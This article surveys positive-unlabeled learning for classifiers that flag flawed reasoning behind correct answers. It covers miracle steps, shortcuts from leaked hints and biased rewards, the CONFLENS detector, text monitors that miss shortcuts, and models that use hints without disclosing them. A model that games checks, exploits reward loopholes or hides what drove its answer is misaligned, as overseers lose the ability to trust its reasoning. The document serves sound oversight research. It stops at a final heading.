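# Positive-unlabeled learning for detecting bad reasoning behind correct answers

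## What the classifier must learn and why correct answers mislead it

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a two-class classifier from labeled examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both. Bekker and Davis (2020) give medical records as a typical case in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a missing diagnosis does not mean that the patient is healthy. Developers of language models have a similar problem. They can easily test whether a model's final answer is right, but they have far more trouble telling whether the reasoning behind it is sound. A wrong answer is good evidence of a flaw somewhere, but a right answer is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning, because a model can also reach it by guessing or by making mistakes that happen to cancel out.

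Suppose a model has to solve 2(x − 3) = 10 and writes: "Expanding the bracket gives 2x − 3 = 10. Adding 3 to both sides gives 2x = 16. So x = 8." The first step is wrong because the 2 also multiplies the 3, so the left side should be 2x − 6. The second step is wrong because 10 + 3 is 13, not 16. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 8 is correct.

The text that a model writes on the way to its final answer is its reasoning trace. An outcome check is an automatic test of the final result only, such as answer matching for mathematics or unit tests for code. In answer matching, a program extracts the final answer from the text, converts it to a standard form so that "8" and "x = 8.0" count as equal, and compares it with a stored reference. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, write the resulting reward, for an extracted answer â and a reference answer a*, as

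R = 1 if â = a*, and R = −1 otherwise.

This formula does not include the steps of the trace, so the solution above earns full marks. It is a flawed-but-correct output, which means that it passes the outcome check although its reasoning is invalid or relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without solving the task, such as using a leaked hint or a gap in the check.

Real cases are similar. Ding and colleagues reproduce a 2024 competition problem in which Alice chooses a set A of positive integers and Bob lists every finite set whose largest element belongs to A. Bob's list has 2,024 entries, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of A. The model miscounted Bob's sets and found that no candidate fitted its equation. It chose the numbers from 1 to 10 anyway, which add up to 55. The correct set, {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, also adds up to 55.

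Wrong reasoning does not always reach a correct answer by coincidence. *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, a 2025 study of models correcting students' solutions, found that a model given the reference solution often left the student's first error in place and added further wrong deductions, so that the last line matched the reference.

A flawed method that gives a correct answer can still fail on the next problem. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) describes a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and making the result negative "since there are negatives". This gives −3, which is correct. The same rule gives a negative answer to (−5) − (−8), but the correct answer is 3.

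There is less agreement on how serious an error must be for the reasoning to count as flawed. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted 131 flaws behind correct answers into six types. Some clearly invalidate the reasoning, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. They also counted milder errors, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let their annotators disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer. Under the formal definition in *FAPO*, a single invalid step is enough, but Ding and colleagues also criticize several judge models for focusing on trivial issues like unsimplified fractions. Any estimate of how common flawed reasoning is therefore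 depends on which errors the study counts.

### The detector and its scores

An oversight classifier is a model trained to judge whether another model's reasoning or conduct is sound. Its positive class, the one it tries to detect, is flawed reasoning. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are flawed, and recall is the share of flawed outputs the classifier flags.

A model can have high recall but low precision when the errors it looks for are rare. Imran and Bulathwela tested Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model, on student answers from the mathematics platform Eedi. It caught 84% of the correct answers that rested on a misconception and wrongly flagged only 6% of the sound ones. But correct answers that rested on a misconception made up just 1.6% of the responses, so the model raised about 4.3 false alarms for every genuine detection, a precision of roughly 0.19.

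A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen flawed output above a randomly chosen sound one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how common flaws are, so a classifier can have a high AUROC even when its precision is this low.

### One thousand solutions

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 solutions from a model and runs an outcome check on them. The check rejects 400 and accepts 600. Assume that all 400 wrong answers come from flawed reasoning, and that 150 of the 600 correct answers also do, while the other 450 come from sound reasoning. Three rates describe this data.

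- The class prior is the share of all examples that belong to the positive class: (400 + 150) / 1,000 = 0.55.
- The label frequency is the share of positive examples that carry a label. If the wrong answers are the labeled flaws, it is 400 / 550 ≈ 0.73.
- The contamination rate is the share of correct outputs whose reasoning is flawed: 150 / 600 = 0.25. This is within the 20% to 40% that Ding and colleagues measured for three models.

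Bekker and Davis show that the label frequency equals the labeled share of the data divided by the class prior, here 0.40 / 0.55. The developer can measure the labeled share but not the class prior. If only 60 of the correct outputs had been flawed, the class prior would have been 0.46 and the label frequency 0.87, but the outcome check would still have produced 400 failures and 600 passes.

Definitions of the class prior also vary. When the labeled and unlabeled examples come from two separate samples, Bekker and Davis define the class prior within the unlabeled set alone. By that definition, the class prior for the 600 correct outputs is 0.25, the same as the contamination rate.

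The assumption about the 400 is a simplification, but a fairly safe one. Answer-matching rules sometimes reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, according to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026). In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that when a language model checked its own solutions to olympiad problems, about 96% to 97% of the solutions it rejected were wrong. For public unit tests, the figure is 100% by construction, because a program that fails a valid test cannot be correct.

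### Treating every correct output as good

The obvious way to train the classifier is to treat the 400 as bad examples and all 600 as good ones. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did essentially this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions per problem, labeled them by final answer alone, and trained a verifier to predict the label. They noted that some solutions would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) repeats the warning about automatic grading. The problem is tolerable when the goal is to pick out right answers, as it was in 2021, but the 150 are the cases an oversight classifier is meant to catch.

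With the usual training loss, an output labeled good has a loss of −ln p, where p is the classifier's estimated probability that the output is good. If the classifier correctly gives one of the 150 a low probability, p = 0.1, the loss is 2.30. If it wrongly gives the same output p = 0.9, the loss is only 0.11. Training therefore pushes the classifier toward approving all 150.

One extreme classifier ignores the reasoning, works out the answer itself and flags every output that disagrees. It matches the developer's labels perfectly. Measured against the truth, its precision is still 1, but its recall is 400 / 550 ≈ 0.73 because it catches none of the 150 correct answers with bad reasoning. Its AUROC is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.5 ≈ 0.86, because it ranks the wrong answers above all sound outputs but scores the 150 the same as sound ones. The AUROC is this high only because the test includes wrong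 answers, and it drops to 0.5 on correct answers alone.

The other classifier judges reasoning flawlessly and flags all 550. The developer's labels make 150 of those flags look like false alarms, so its apparent precision is 0.73. A developer who chose between the two classifiers using held-out data labeled the same way would discard the better one.

A trained classifier will usually land somewhere between these extremes. If the same kind of bad step appears behind both wrong and right answers, the classifier still learns something about it from the 400 wrong answers, and the 150 mislabeled examples only weaken the signal. But answer correctness separates the two label groups perfectly, so a classifier that can work out the answer gains little from reading the steps.

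Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, tested the effect of the contaminated labels. They trained one verifier using all correct answers as good examples. For a second verifier, the language model that had written the solutions compared them in pairs, and only the winners served as good examples. Each verifier then had to pick the one valid solution out of five, a task with a 20% chance of success by guessing. Two of the other solutions reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. The first verifier succeeded on 38.9% of science questions from the ARC-Challenge set and the second on 53.1%. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several facts, the figures were 30.1% and 39.0%.

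A related experiment on StrategyQA gradually replaced the ordinary good examples with ones that GPT-4 had judged valid. The verifier became better at finding valid reasoning, but its rate of choosing right answers hardly changed. Anyone who tracked only that rate would have missed the improvement, and presumably the original problem too. The verifiers were small by current standards (Llama-2 7B) and GPT-4 decided which reasoning was valid, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to newer models.

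A correct answer can still mislead a classifier trained on clean labels. Imran and Bulathwela fine-tuned two small classifiers on labels from human experts, who had marked flawed reasoning even where the answer was right. Both caught at least 98% of the misconceptions behind wrong answers but under 58% of those behind correct ones. The answer itself seems to have misled them. In an exploratory analysis of which words drove the predictions, the answer carried more weight than the student's explanation when the classifier missed a flaw, and less when it caught one. The training data had so few flawed-but-correct cases that "right answer, so right reasoning" was an easy rule to learn.

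### Three ways to cast the data

PU learning treats the 600 correct-answer outputs as unlabeled instead of good, because the mix of sound and flawed reasoning among them is unknown. The developer can choose which outputs to treat as labeled. For example, suppose that an audit finds cheating in 30 of the 150 flawed-but-correct outputs, or that reviewers confirm 90 of the 450 sound ones.

| Labeled class | Unlabeled set | Label frequency | Flawed share of unlabeled set |
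|---|---|---|---|
| 400 wrong answers, as flaws | 600 correct outputs | 400 / 550 ≈ 0.73 | 150 / 600 = 0.25 |
| 30 caught cheats, as flaws | 570 other passing outputs | 30 / 150 = 0.20 | 120 / 570 ≈ 0.21 |
| 90 verified outputs, as sound | 510 other correct outputs | 90 / 450 = 0.20 | 150 / 510 ≈ 0.29 |

Wrong answers are the easiest source of labeled flaws, because the outcome check already identifies them. Xu and colleagues use the term "one-sided verifiability" for cases where a failed check is trustworthy evidence of failure but a passed check means only that the tests found no fault. Their training method therefore suppresses rejected outputs and never treats accepted ones as correct demonstrations. Wrong answers may still be a poor guide for an oversight classifier, because their flaws all led to wrong answers and the classifier must find flaws that did not.

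Labeling caught cheating avoids that mismatch, at least in part, because both the labeled and the unlabeled outputs passed the check. It suits cases where the main concern is a model gaming the test rather than making algebra mistakes. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines science benchmarks, conjectures that such behavior comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model by rewarding outputs that pass an outcome check. Under that reward, guessing an answer and then verifying it always beats giving up, and it receives the same reward as a real derivation. However, these labels are few and cover only the cheating that somebody noticed, so a classifier trained on them could become very good at detecting clumsy cheating but miss subtler cases.

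In the third option, reviewers certify some correct outputs as sound. These become the labeled class, and the classifier looks for unlabeled outputs that do not resemble them. This helps if new kinds of flaws keep appearing, because nobody has to anticipate what they look like. But checking every step of a long solution is slow, so reviewers may well certify mostly short, easy ones. The classifier could then flag an unusual but valid proof because reviewers had certified nothing like it.

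### "Positive" and "false positive"

The literature uses "false positive" in incompatible ways. When flawed reasoning is the positive class, a false positive is a sound output that the classifier flags as flawed. In much of the work on mathematical reasoning, the term means nearly the reverse. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) and Wang and colleagues apply it to a correct final answer with incomplete or incorrect reasoning. Xu and colleagues use it for a solution that passes a partial check but is wrong. In *ScalePRM* (2025), which concerns models that grade individual steps, a false positive is a sound step marked as incorrect.

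Wang and colleagues also calculate the "false positive rate" differently from a statistician who treats passing the check as the positive result. They divide the number of flawed-but-correct outputs by the number of correct ones, which gives the contamination rate, 150 / 600 = 0.25 in the example. The statistician would divide by all flawed outputs, which gives 150 / 550 ≈ 0.27. The two rates are close here, but if the model had produced 4,000 wrong answers alongside the same 600 correct ones, the first would still be 0.25 and the second would be under 0.04.

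The word "positive" on its own is just as ambiguous. Kawabata and Sugawara use it for good solutions. In Ding and colleagues' term "flawed positives", it refers to the correct answer, but they compute precision and recall with the flawed outputs as the class to detect. High recall in their tables therefore means that a judge caught most of the flawed outputs.

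## How often correct answers rest on flawed written reasoning

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced Google's mathematics model Minerva, reports a manual check of how often the model's correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. The check used 100 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students, with 20 questions at each of five difficulty levels. The 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva answered them at temperature zero, meaning that it always chose its most likely next word. A correct answer counted as flawed if the reasoning was incomplete or incorrect. The rate of flawed reasoning among correct answers was under 5% at the easiest level, 30% at the hardest and about 8% overall.

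Easy questions count for more in the overall figure, because it weights each level by how often Minerva answered correctly there. An unweighted average of the five levels is about 11%. The 30% figure is also very uncertain, because it comes from at most 20 solutions. If 6 out of 20 were flawed, the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. Minerva is long obsolete, but later audits have found a similar rise in flawed reasoning as questions get harder.

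### Difficulty and guessing

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model made by their own team at Alibaba. They randomly selected solutions with correct answers and checked the steps by hand. Errors in the steps were more common on Omni-MATH's olympiad problems than on GSM8K's grade-school word problems. Ding and colleagues put the highest rates of such errors in this earlier work at about 50%.

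Wang and colleagues also used human annotators. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote 256 solutions to each problem, and a separate scoring model selected the best one. The problems came from MATH, Omni-MATH and AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The contamination rate again rose with difficulty, but larger models were not necessarily more reliable. On AIME, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the general-purpose Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

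Mang and colleagues published enough counts to calculate rates for four benchmarks. They trained two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B, one rewarded for correct final answers and the other for sound reasoning. Human annotators and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the same 859 solutions with correct answers.

| Benchmark | Correct-answer solutions | Flawed, according to people | Flawed, according to Gemini |
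|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% | 51% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% | 52% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |
| All | 859 | 35% | 45% |

People found flaws in 38% of the correct solutions from the version trained only on final answers. Difficulty does not explain all the differences in the table, because AMC is an easier competition than AIME. But 71 solutions are too few to show a real difference between 41% and 45%. Each version also answered every question four times, so a few troublesome questions can shift a rate considerably.

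Simple arithmetic explains much of the rise with difficulty. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and suppose that these always reach the right answer. Let g be the chance that a flawed attempt reaches it anyway. The contamination rate is then

(1 − s)g / [s + (1 − s)g].

With g = 0.05, the rate is about 1% on problems that the model solves soundly 80% of the time, but 31% on problems that it solves soundly 10% of the time. Flawed attempts are equally likely to reach the correct answer in both cases, but the model produces fewer sound solutions on the harder problems.

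The format of the question affects g. Ding and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with RLVR and read 20 of its correct solutions from each of three benchmarks. They found unreliable reasoning in 4 of the 20 from AIME 2024, 1 of the 20 from AIME 2025, and 10 of the 20 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice with four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. The model answered 51% of these questions correctly. If it had either reasoned soundly or guessed at random on each question, about 32% of its correct answers would have been lucky guesses. The observed rate of 50% is higher, perhaps because a model can often rule out an option or two without being able to derive the answer.

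### What the flaws look like

Mang and colleagues built their list of six flaw types from 680 solutions written by the version of Qwen3-4B trained on final answers, four for each of 170 questions. Gemini drafted the categories, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then reviewed the solutions and could propose further types.

| Type | Typical case | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The solution divides by x without checking that x is not zero. | 34 |
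| Numerical coincidence | The solution gives a probability as 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way. | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | The solution tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares the rule true for every n. | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The solution works out x = −827 from a wrong equation, then writes x = 73, which is correct. | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The solution assumes without proof that the largest triangle is equilateral. | 18 |
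| Irrelevant errors | The solution gets the imaginary part of a number wrong, but the question needs only the real part. | 15 |

Neglected preconditions, overgeneralization and unverified assumptions account for 73 of the 131 flaws. A solution with one of these flaws may contain no false statement. For example, a rule may in fact hold for every n, or x may in fact be nonzero, but the solution doesn't show it. A classifier that only checks for false statements would miss many of these flaws.

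Wang and colleagues sort flaws more coarsely, into jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors. Their example of a jump is extreme. Llama 3.1 70B answered an AIME problem about overlapping subsets in seven titled steps, each describing a calculation, but it did none of the calculations and still ended with the correct answer, 245. In their example of a calculation error, the model has to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It gives the sum as 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 in both cases.

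To investigate the source of correct answers that follow miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other flaws. Sixty-four attempts is a lot, but many of these problems have hundreds of possible answers or more. The researchers suspect that the correct answers come partly from memorized training data, although they describe the evidence as correlational.

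### Strictness and the choice of judge

Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a missing justification is a flaw. One problem in Wang and colleagues' collection is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model assumed that the expression equals 1 at x = 0, −1 at x = ½ and 1 at x = 1, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1. It checked that this expression stays within the limits. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 17, the correct answer, but the model never showed that no other choice does better. Wang and colleagues present this as a logical error, but many people would accept the solution in a competition that requires only the answer.

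Studies also differ on whether to count errors that a model later corrects, which are common in models trained to reason at length. Mang and colleagues told Gemini not to count them, but the one-invalid-step definition in *FAPO*, read literally, includes them. The two rules could give very different rates of flawed reasoning on long traces full of false starts. Ding and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance on self-correction could itself be a kind of flaw once a model can solve the problem directly.

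The measured rate of flawed reasoning also depends on the judge. In the benchmark table above, people and Gemini assessed the same solutions, but Gemini's rate was ten percentage points higher overall and twice as high on MATH. Most large-scale figures come from model judges, so they may overstate the problem if those judges are as strict as Gemini. Model judges can also give lower rates than people do. For their 32-billion-parameter model, Ding and colleagues found rates of 15.5% on AIME 2024, 10.9% on AIME 2025 and 45.7% on GPQA-Diamond with an automatic judge, and 20%, 5% and 50% with human checks. The two sets are reasonably close, given that each human figure rests on only 20 solutions.

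### Flaws during reinforcement learning

Ding and colleagues measured contamination rates of 20% to 40% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics training problems. They then used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set, rewarding correct final answers. The model's accuracy rose steadily, but its contamination rate, as judged by Qwen3-32B, stayed near 30% throughout.

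This is surprising because, in a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues found that flawed solutions were common on problems a model rarely solved and much less common on problems it usually solved. More accurate models should therefore produce a smaller share of flawed solutions. They attribute the discrepancy to the reward, which reinforces flawed solutions as strongly as sound ones. The mix of problems may also contribute. As the model improves, it starts to get right answers on problems it previously couldn't solve, and those early successes are the most likely to be flawed.

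If the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays constant, the number of such answers grows as the model solves more problems. At 30%, a model that answers 200 of 1,000 problems correctly produces 60 of these, and one that answers 600 correctly produces 180. If the result holds for other models, a developer cannot get a set of examples free of flawed reasoning just by waiting until later in training. However, the experiment followed one small model, and a judge that became stricter or more lenient as the solutions changed could have hidden a real trend.

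### Choosing among many samples

Developers often sample many solutions to a hard problem and keep the correct ones. They commonly measure success with pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N samples has the right answer. This measure is unusually vulnerable to luck. If a model with no mathematical ability picked a random whole number from 0 to 999 for every AIME problem, each guess would have a 0.1% chance of being right. Over 1,024 guesses, its chance of being right at least once would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%.

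Real models do not guess this blindly, but audits still find flawed reasoning behind some of their correct answers. Minerva's 62-billion-parameter version had a pass@256 of 84.5% on MATH, meaning at least one of 256 samples reached the correct answer on 84.5% of problems. Its developers inspected problems where majority voting had failed and only one sample had the correct answer, and they estimated that 30% of those samples used flawed reasoning. They estimated that pass@256 would be above 68% with flawed solutions excluded.

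The gap was wider in Mang and colleagues' test of Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024. With 1,024 samples per problem, the version trained on final answers reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but only 26.7% of the problems had a solution with the right answer that Gemini also accepted. Gemini therefore rejected every such solution on more than half of the apparently solved problems. Its strict grading probably exaggerates this gap.

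Choosing better among the samples has limited benefit. Wang and colleagues compared pass@N with the accuracy of a single solution picked by a scoring model. Pass@N was much higher when a program checked the answers, but much of the gap disappeared when people read the reasoning. For many of the hardest problems, none of the samples had sound reasoning. A training set that keeps rare correct answers to hard problems is therefore likely to have a higher contamination rate than an audit of one solution per problem would suggest.

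### Leading models on selected questions

The models in these audits are mostly small or old. Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025, but on 32 deliberately difficult questions. They included only questions that their own small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, with flawed reasoning behind every correct answer. Each leading model answered each question once, and human annotators read the responses.

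| Model | Flawed solutions among correct answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

The selection rule favors questions where a solver can skip the hard part and still be right, so these are not base rates, and the rates could be far lower on ordinary questions. One of the selected questions concerns two rectangles with corners D, E, C and F on a single line. It does not give the order of the four points, so a full solution has to consider the possible arrangements, which all four models overlooked.

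The ranking is also rough. GPT-5 had only 29 correct answers, so its true rate on questions like these could be anywhere from about 4% to 32%. The annotators noted that o4-mini often wrote very short solutions that were hard to assess, so some of its 12 failures may reflect omitted steps rather than wrong ones. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, and the newer models' rates may be quite different.

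The test does show that strong models can overlook the same things a weaker model does. This is a problem for anyone who plans to use them as judges, because a model that overlooks a missing case in its own solution may well overlook it in another model's.

### Wrong results that pass a weak check

In all the cases so far, the final answer was correct. With code, it may be wrong, because a program can pass the few public tests that come with a problem but fail on other inputs. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens for two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by comparing the public test results with whether each program was actually correct. They made the same comparison for ZebraLogic, logic puzzles where the check covers only the format and the permitted values, and for OlympiadBench, where each model looked for errors in its own solutions.

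| Task and check | Accepted solutions that were wrong (4B / 8B) | Wrong solutions that the check caught (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 20.7% / 19.7% | 91.3% / 91.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 24.0% / 25.9% | 89.2% / 88.0% |
| TACO, public tests | 64.5% / 66.8% | 87.9% / 82.5% |
| ZebraLogic, format and values | 73.0% / 77.5% | 34.8% / 56.2% |
| OlympiadBench, self-check | 46.3% / 44.4% | 12.5% / 8.8% |

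The public tests for CodeContests and TACO are about equally good at catching the 4B model's wrong programs, yet the share of wrong programs among those accepted is three times as high on TACO. This is because fewer of the model's TACO programs are correct, which is also why contamination is higher on hard mathematics problems. Since a valid test never rejects a correct program, the two rates for each benchmark imply that about 25% of the programs were correct on CodeContests and 6% on TACO. Out of 1,000 programs, the tests would accept about 65 wrong ones and 250 correct ones on CodeContests, compared with about 113 wrong ones and 62 correct ones on TACO. Most of the accepted TACO programs would therefore be wrong, even though the tests catch nearly nine in ten wrong programs.

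These figures measure something different from the contamination rates for mathematics, because more thorough tests can catch a wrong program, but checking the answer x = 8 again would not reveal the two algebra errors that cancel to produce it.

A developer who treats every program that passes its public tests as a good example will accept some wrong programs and some working programs that rest on flawed reasoning. If wrong programs generally come from flawed reasoning, the 20.7% for CodeContests is a minimum for the share of bad examples in the accepted set, because it leaves out the working programs with flawed reasoning.

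## Shortcuts that the written reasoning does not show

The audits of mathematical reasoning relied on readers who could find a flaw in the trace. But the steps can be correct even when the model took its answer from somewhere else. Suppose a prompt asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and also mentions that the answer is 30 cm. The model writes that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13 and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. The text would be the same whether the model reached 30 through these steps or copied it from the prompt and then wrote steps that lead there.

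*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backward from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

### Removing the hint and trying again

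Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, define a shortcut by what happens without it. A trace counts as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes the check while a hint or loophole is present but fails once the researchers remove it. They created three situations in which small models could take shortcuts:

- **Explicit hint.** The prompt states that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X, where X is correct.
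- **Implicit hint.** In mathematics, the question's index number is the correct answer. RLVR teaches the model to exploit this.
- **Reward bias.** During RLVR, the check for mathematics problems also accepts any number divisible by 5.

For the hints, let a be the model's answer with the hint, a′ its answer to the same question without the hint, and V a check that returns 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails. The trace is a shortcut if V(a) = 1 and V(a′) = 0. For the biased check V_b, the answer stays the same and the check changes, so the trace is a shortcut if V_b(a) = 1 and V(a) = 0.

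A better check would catch a wrong answer that passes only because it is divisible by 5, but no outcome check can catch an answer copied from a correct hint, because the copied answer is correct.

The definition can still mislabel individual traces. A model may copy a hint that it didn't need, then also pass without the hint, so the trace counts as faithful. Or it may solve the problem properly when the hint is present but fail by chance without it, so a sound trace counts as a shortcut. If p is the chance that the model solves the problem without help, the test labels a copied answer as faithful with probability p and a properly derived answer as a shortcut with probability 1 − p. For example, if p = 0.3 and 100 answers pass, of which 60 are copied and 40 derived, the test would on average label 18 of the copied answers as faithful and 28 of the derived ones as shortcuts, so 46 of the 100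 labels would be wrong.

Repeating both runs many times gives a more reliable result, but only for the problem as a whole. If the model passes 90% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, then at least (0.90 − 0.30) / 0.90, or two-thirds, of its passes with the hint depended on the hint. The developer would then know roughly what share of the passing answers are bad but not which ones, the situation PU learning is meant for.

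A more basic limitation is that researchers can only remove a shortcut they know about. Zhang and colleagues knew what to remove because they had planted it, but a developer who suspects an unknown leak in the training data would not.

### Detecting an answer that came too early

Zhang and colleagues also built a detector, CONFLENS, that does not need to know what the shortcut is. It estimates when the model settled on its answer. After each step, the program cuts off the rest of the trace, adds a marker that ends the reasoning and opens the answer, and reads the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The confidence score is the negative entropy of these probabilities:

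C = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

C is −1.39 if four tokens are equally likely, −0.17 if one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, and 0 if one token is certain.

CONFLENS then calculates the area under the curve of confidence over the trace. For example, a model that works out its answer might score −1.39, −1.39, −0.69 and −0.17 at four successive points, an average of −0.91. A model that copied its answer might score −0.17 at all four, and this higher average suggests a shortcut.

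Zhang and colleagues compared CONFLENS with a text monitor in which GPT-4o checked each trace for mistakes, inconsistent logic or signs of deception. The table gives the range across three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

| Task and shortcut | CONFLENS AUROC | CONFLENS F1 | Text monitor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.63–0.66 |
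| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Mathematics, reward bias | 0.90–0.95 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.60–0.62 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.64–0.71 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.69–0.77 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 |
| Code, reward bias | 0.70–0.77 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.38–0.52 |

The text monitor did badly. If half the traces were shortcuts, flagging every trace would give an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the monitor's score in any row. The comparison somewhat favors CONFLENS, because Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold to maximize F1 on validation data. CONFLENS was also much weaker on code, where answers are longer and the first token presumably reveals less about the rest.

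Asking the model how confident it was did not work as a substitute. When Qwen2.5-3B estimated the chance that its mathematics answer would pass, the AUROC for detecting shortcuts from those estimates was 0.28 with an explicit hint and 0.47 with the biased check. The 0.28 means that the model usually reported less confidence when it took a shortcut.

However, early confidence does not prove that a model took a shortcut, because a model that can solve a simple sum without written steps will also assign its answer a high probability from the start. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging mathematics questions, so the detector could raise many more false alarms on an ordinary mix of problems.

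The researchers also tested two reward models, which score responses by estimated quality. Among the responses that these models accepted, the share with correct answers exceeded the share with faithful reasoning by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and about 7 in code, so the models evidently accepted some shortcut traces. When the researchers added a sentence warning that CONFLENS had flagged a response, the models accepted a larger share of faithful responses.

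### Whether models disclose a hint

If models reliably mentioned the hints they used, readers could label shortcuts without positive-unlabeled learning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six types of misleading hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The types included an authority's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, and information that the model should not have had.

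When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints least often, 35.5% of the time, when the hints appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. These rates depend on how acknowledgments are classified, and Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

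Reasoning models usually write a long stretch of thinking and then a shorter answer for the user. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the two parts separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". It covered 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Hint-related words appear in | Cases | Share |
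|---|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In about two-thirds of these cases, the answer did not mention the hint. The share of cases in which only the thinking mentioned it was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, and none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint-related word. Models that followed a professor's opinion mentioned it in both the thinking and the answer 58.8% of the time, but those that followed a supposed earlier answer mentioned it only in the thinking 72.2% of the time.

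Keyword matching misses paraphrases, and it also counts common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of words of thinking unrelated to the hint. The 11.8% is also uncertain because each question has only three wrong options, so a model that is not influenced by the hint will sometimes choose the suggested option by mistake. It then has no use of the hint to disclose.

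These studies measure disclosure, not contamination among correct answers. All 10,506 answers were wrong, so an outcome check would have rejected them all, and the 55.4% does not measure how many correct answers rest on shortcuts. Disclosure may also be much rarer when a hint is right. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Helpful hints are the ones that produce correct answers with flawed reasoning, so if this result from one model holds more widely, tests with misleading hints greatly overstate how often a reader could spot such reasoning.

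### What a written trace is evidence of

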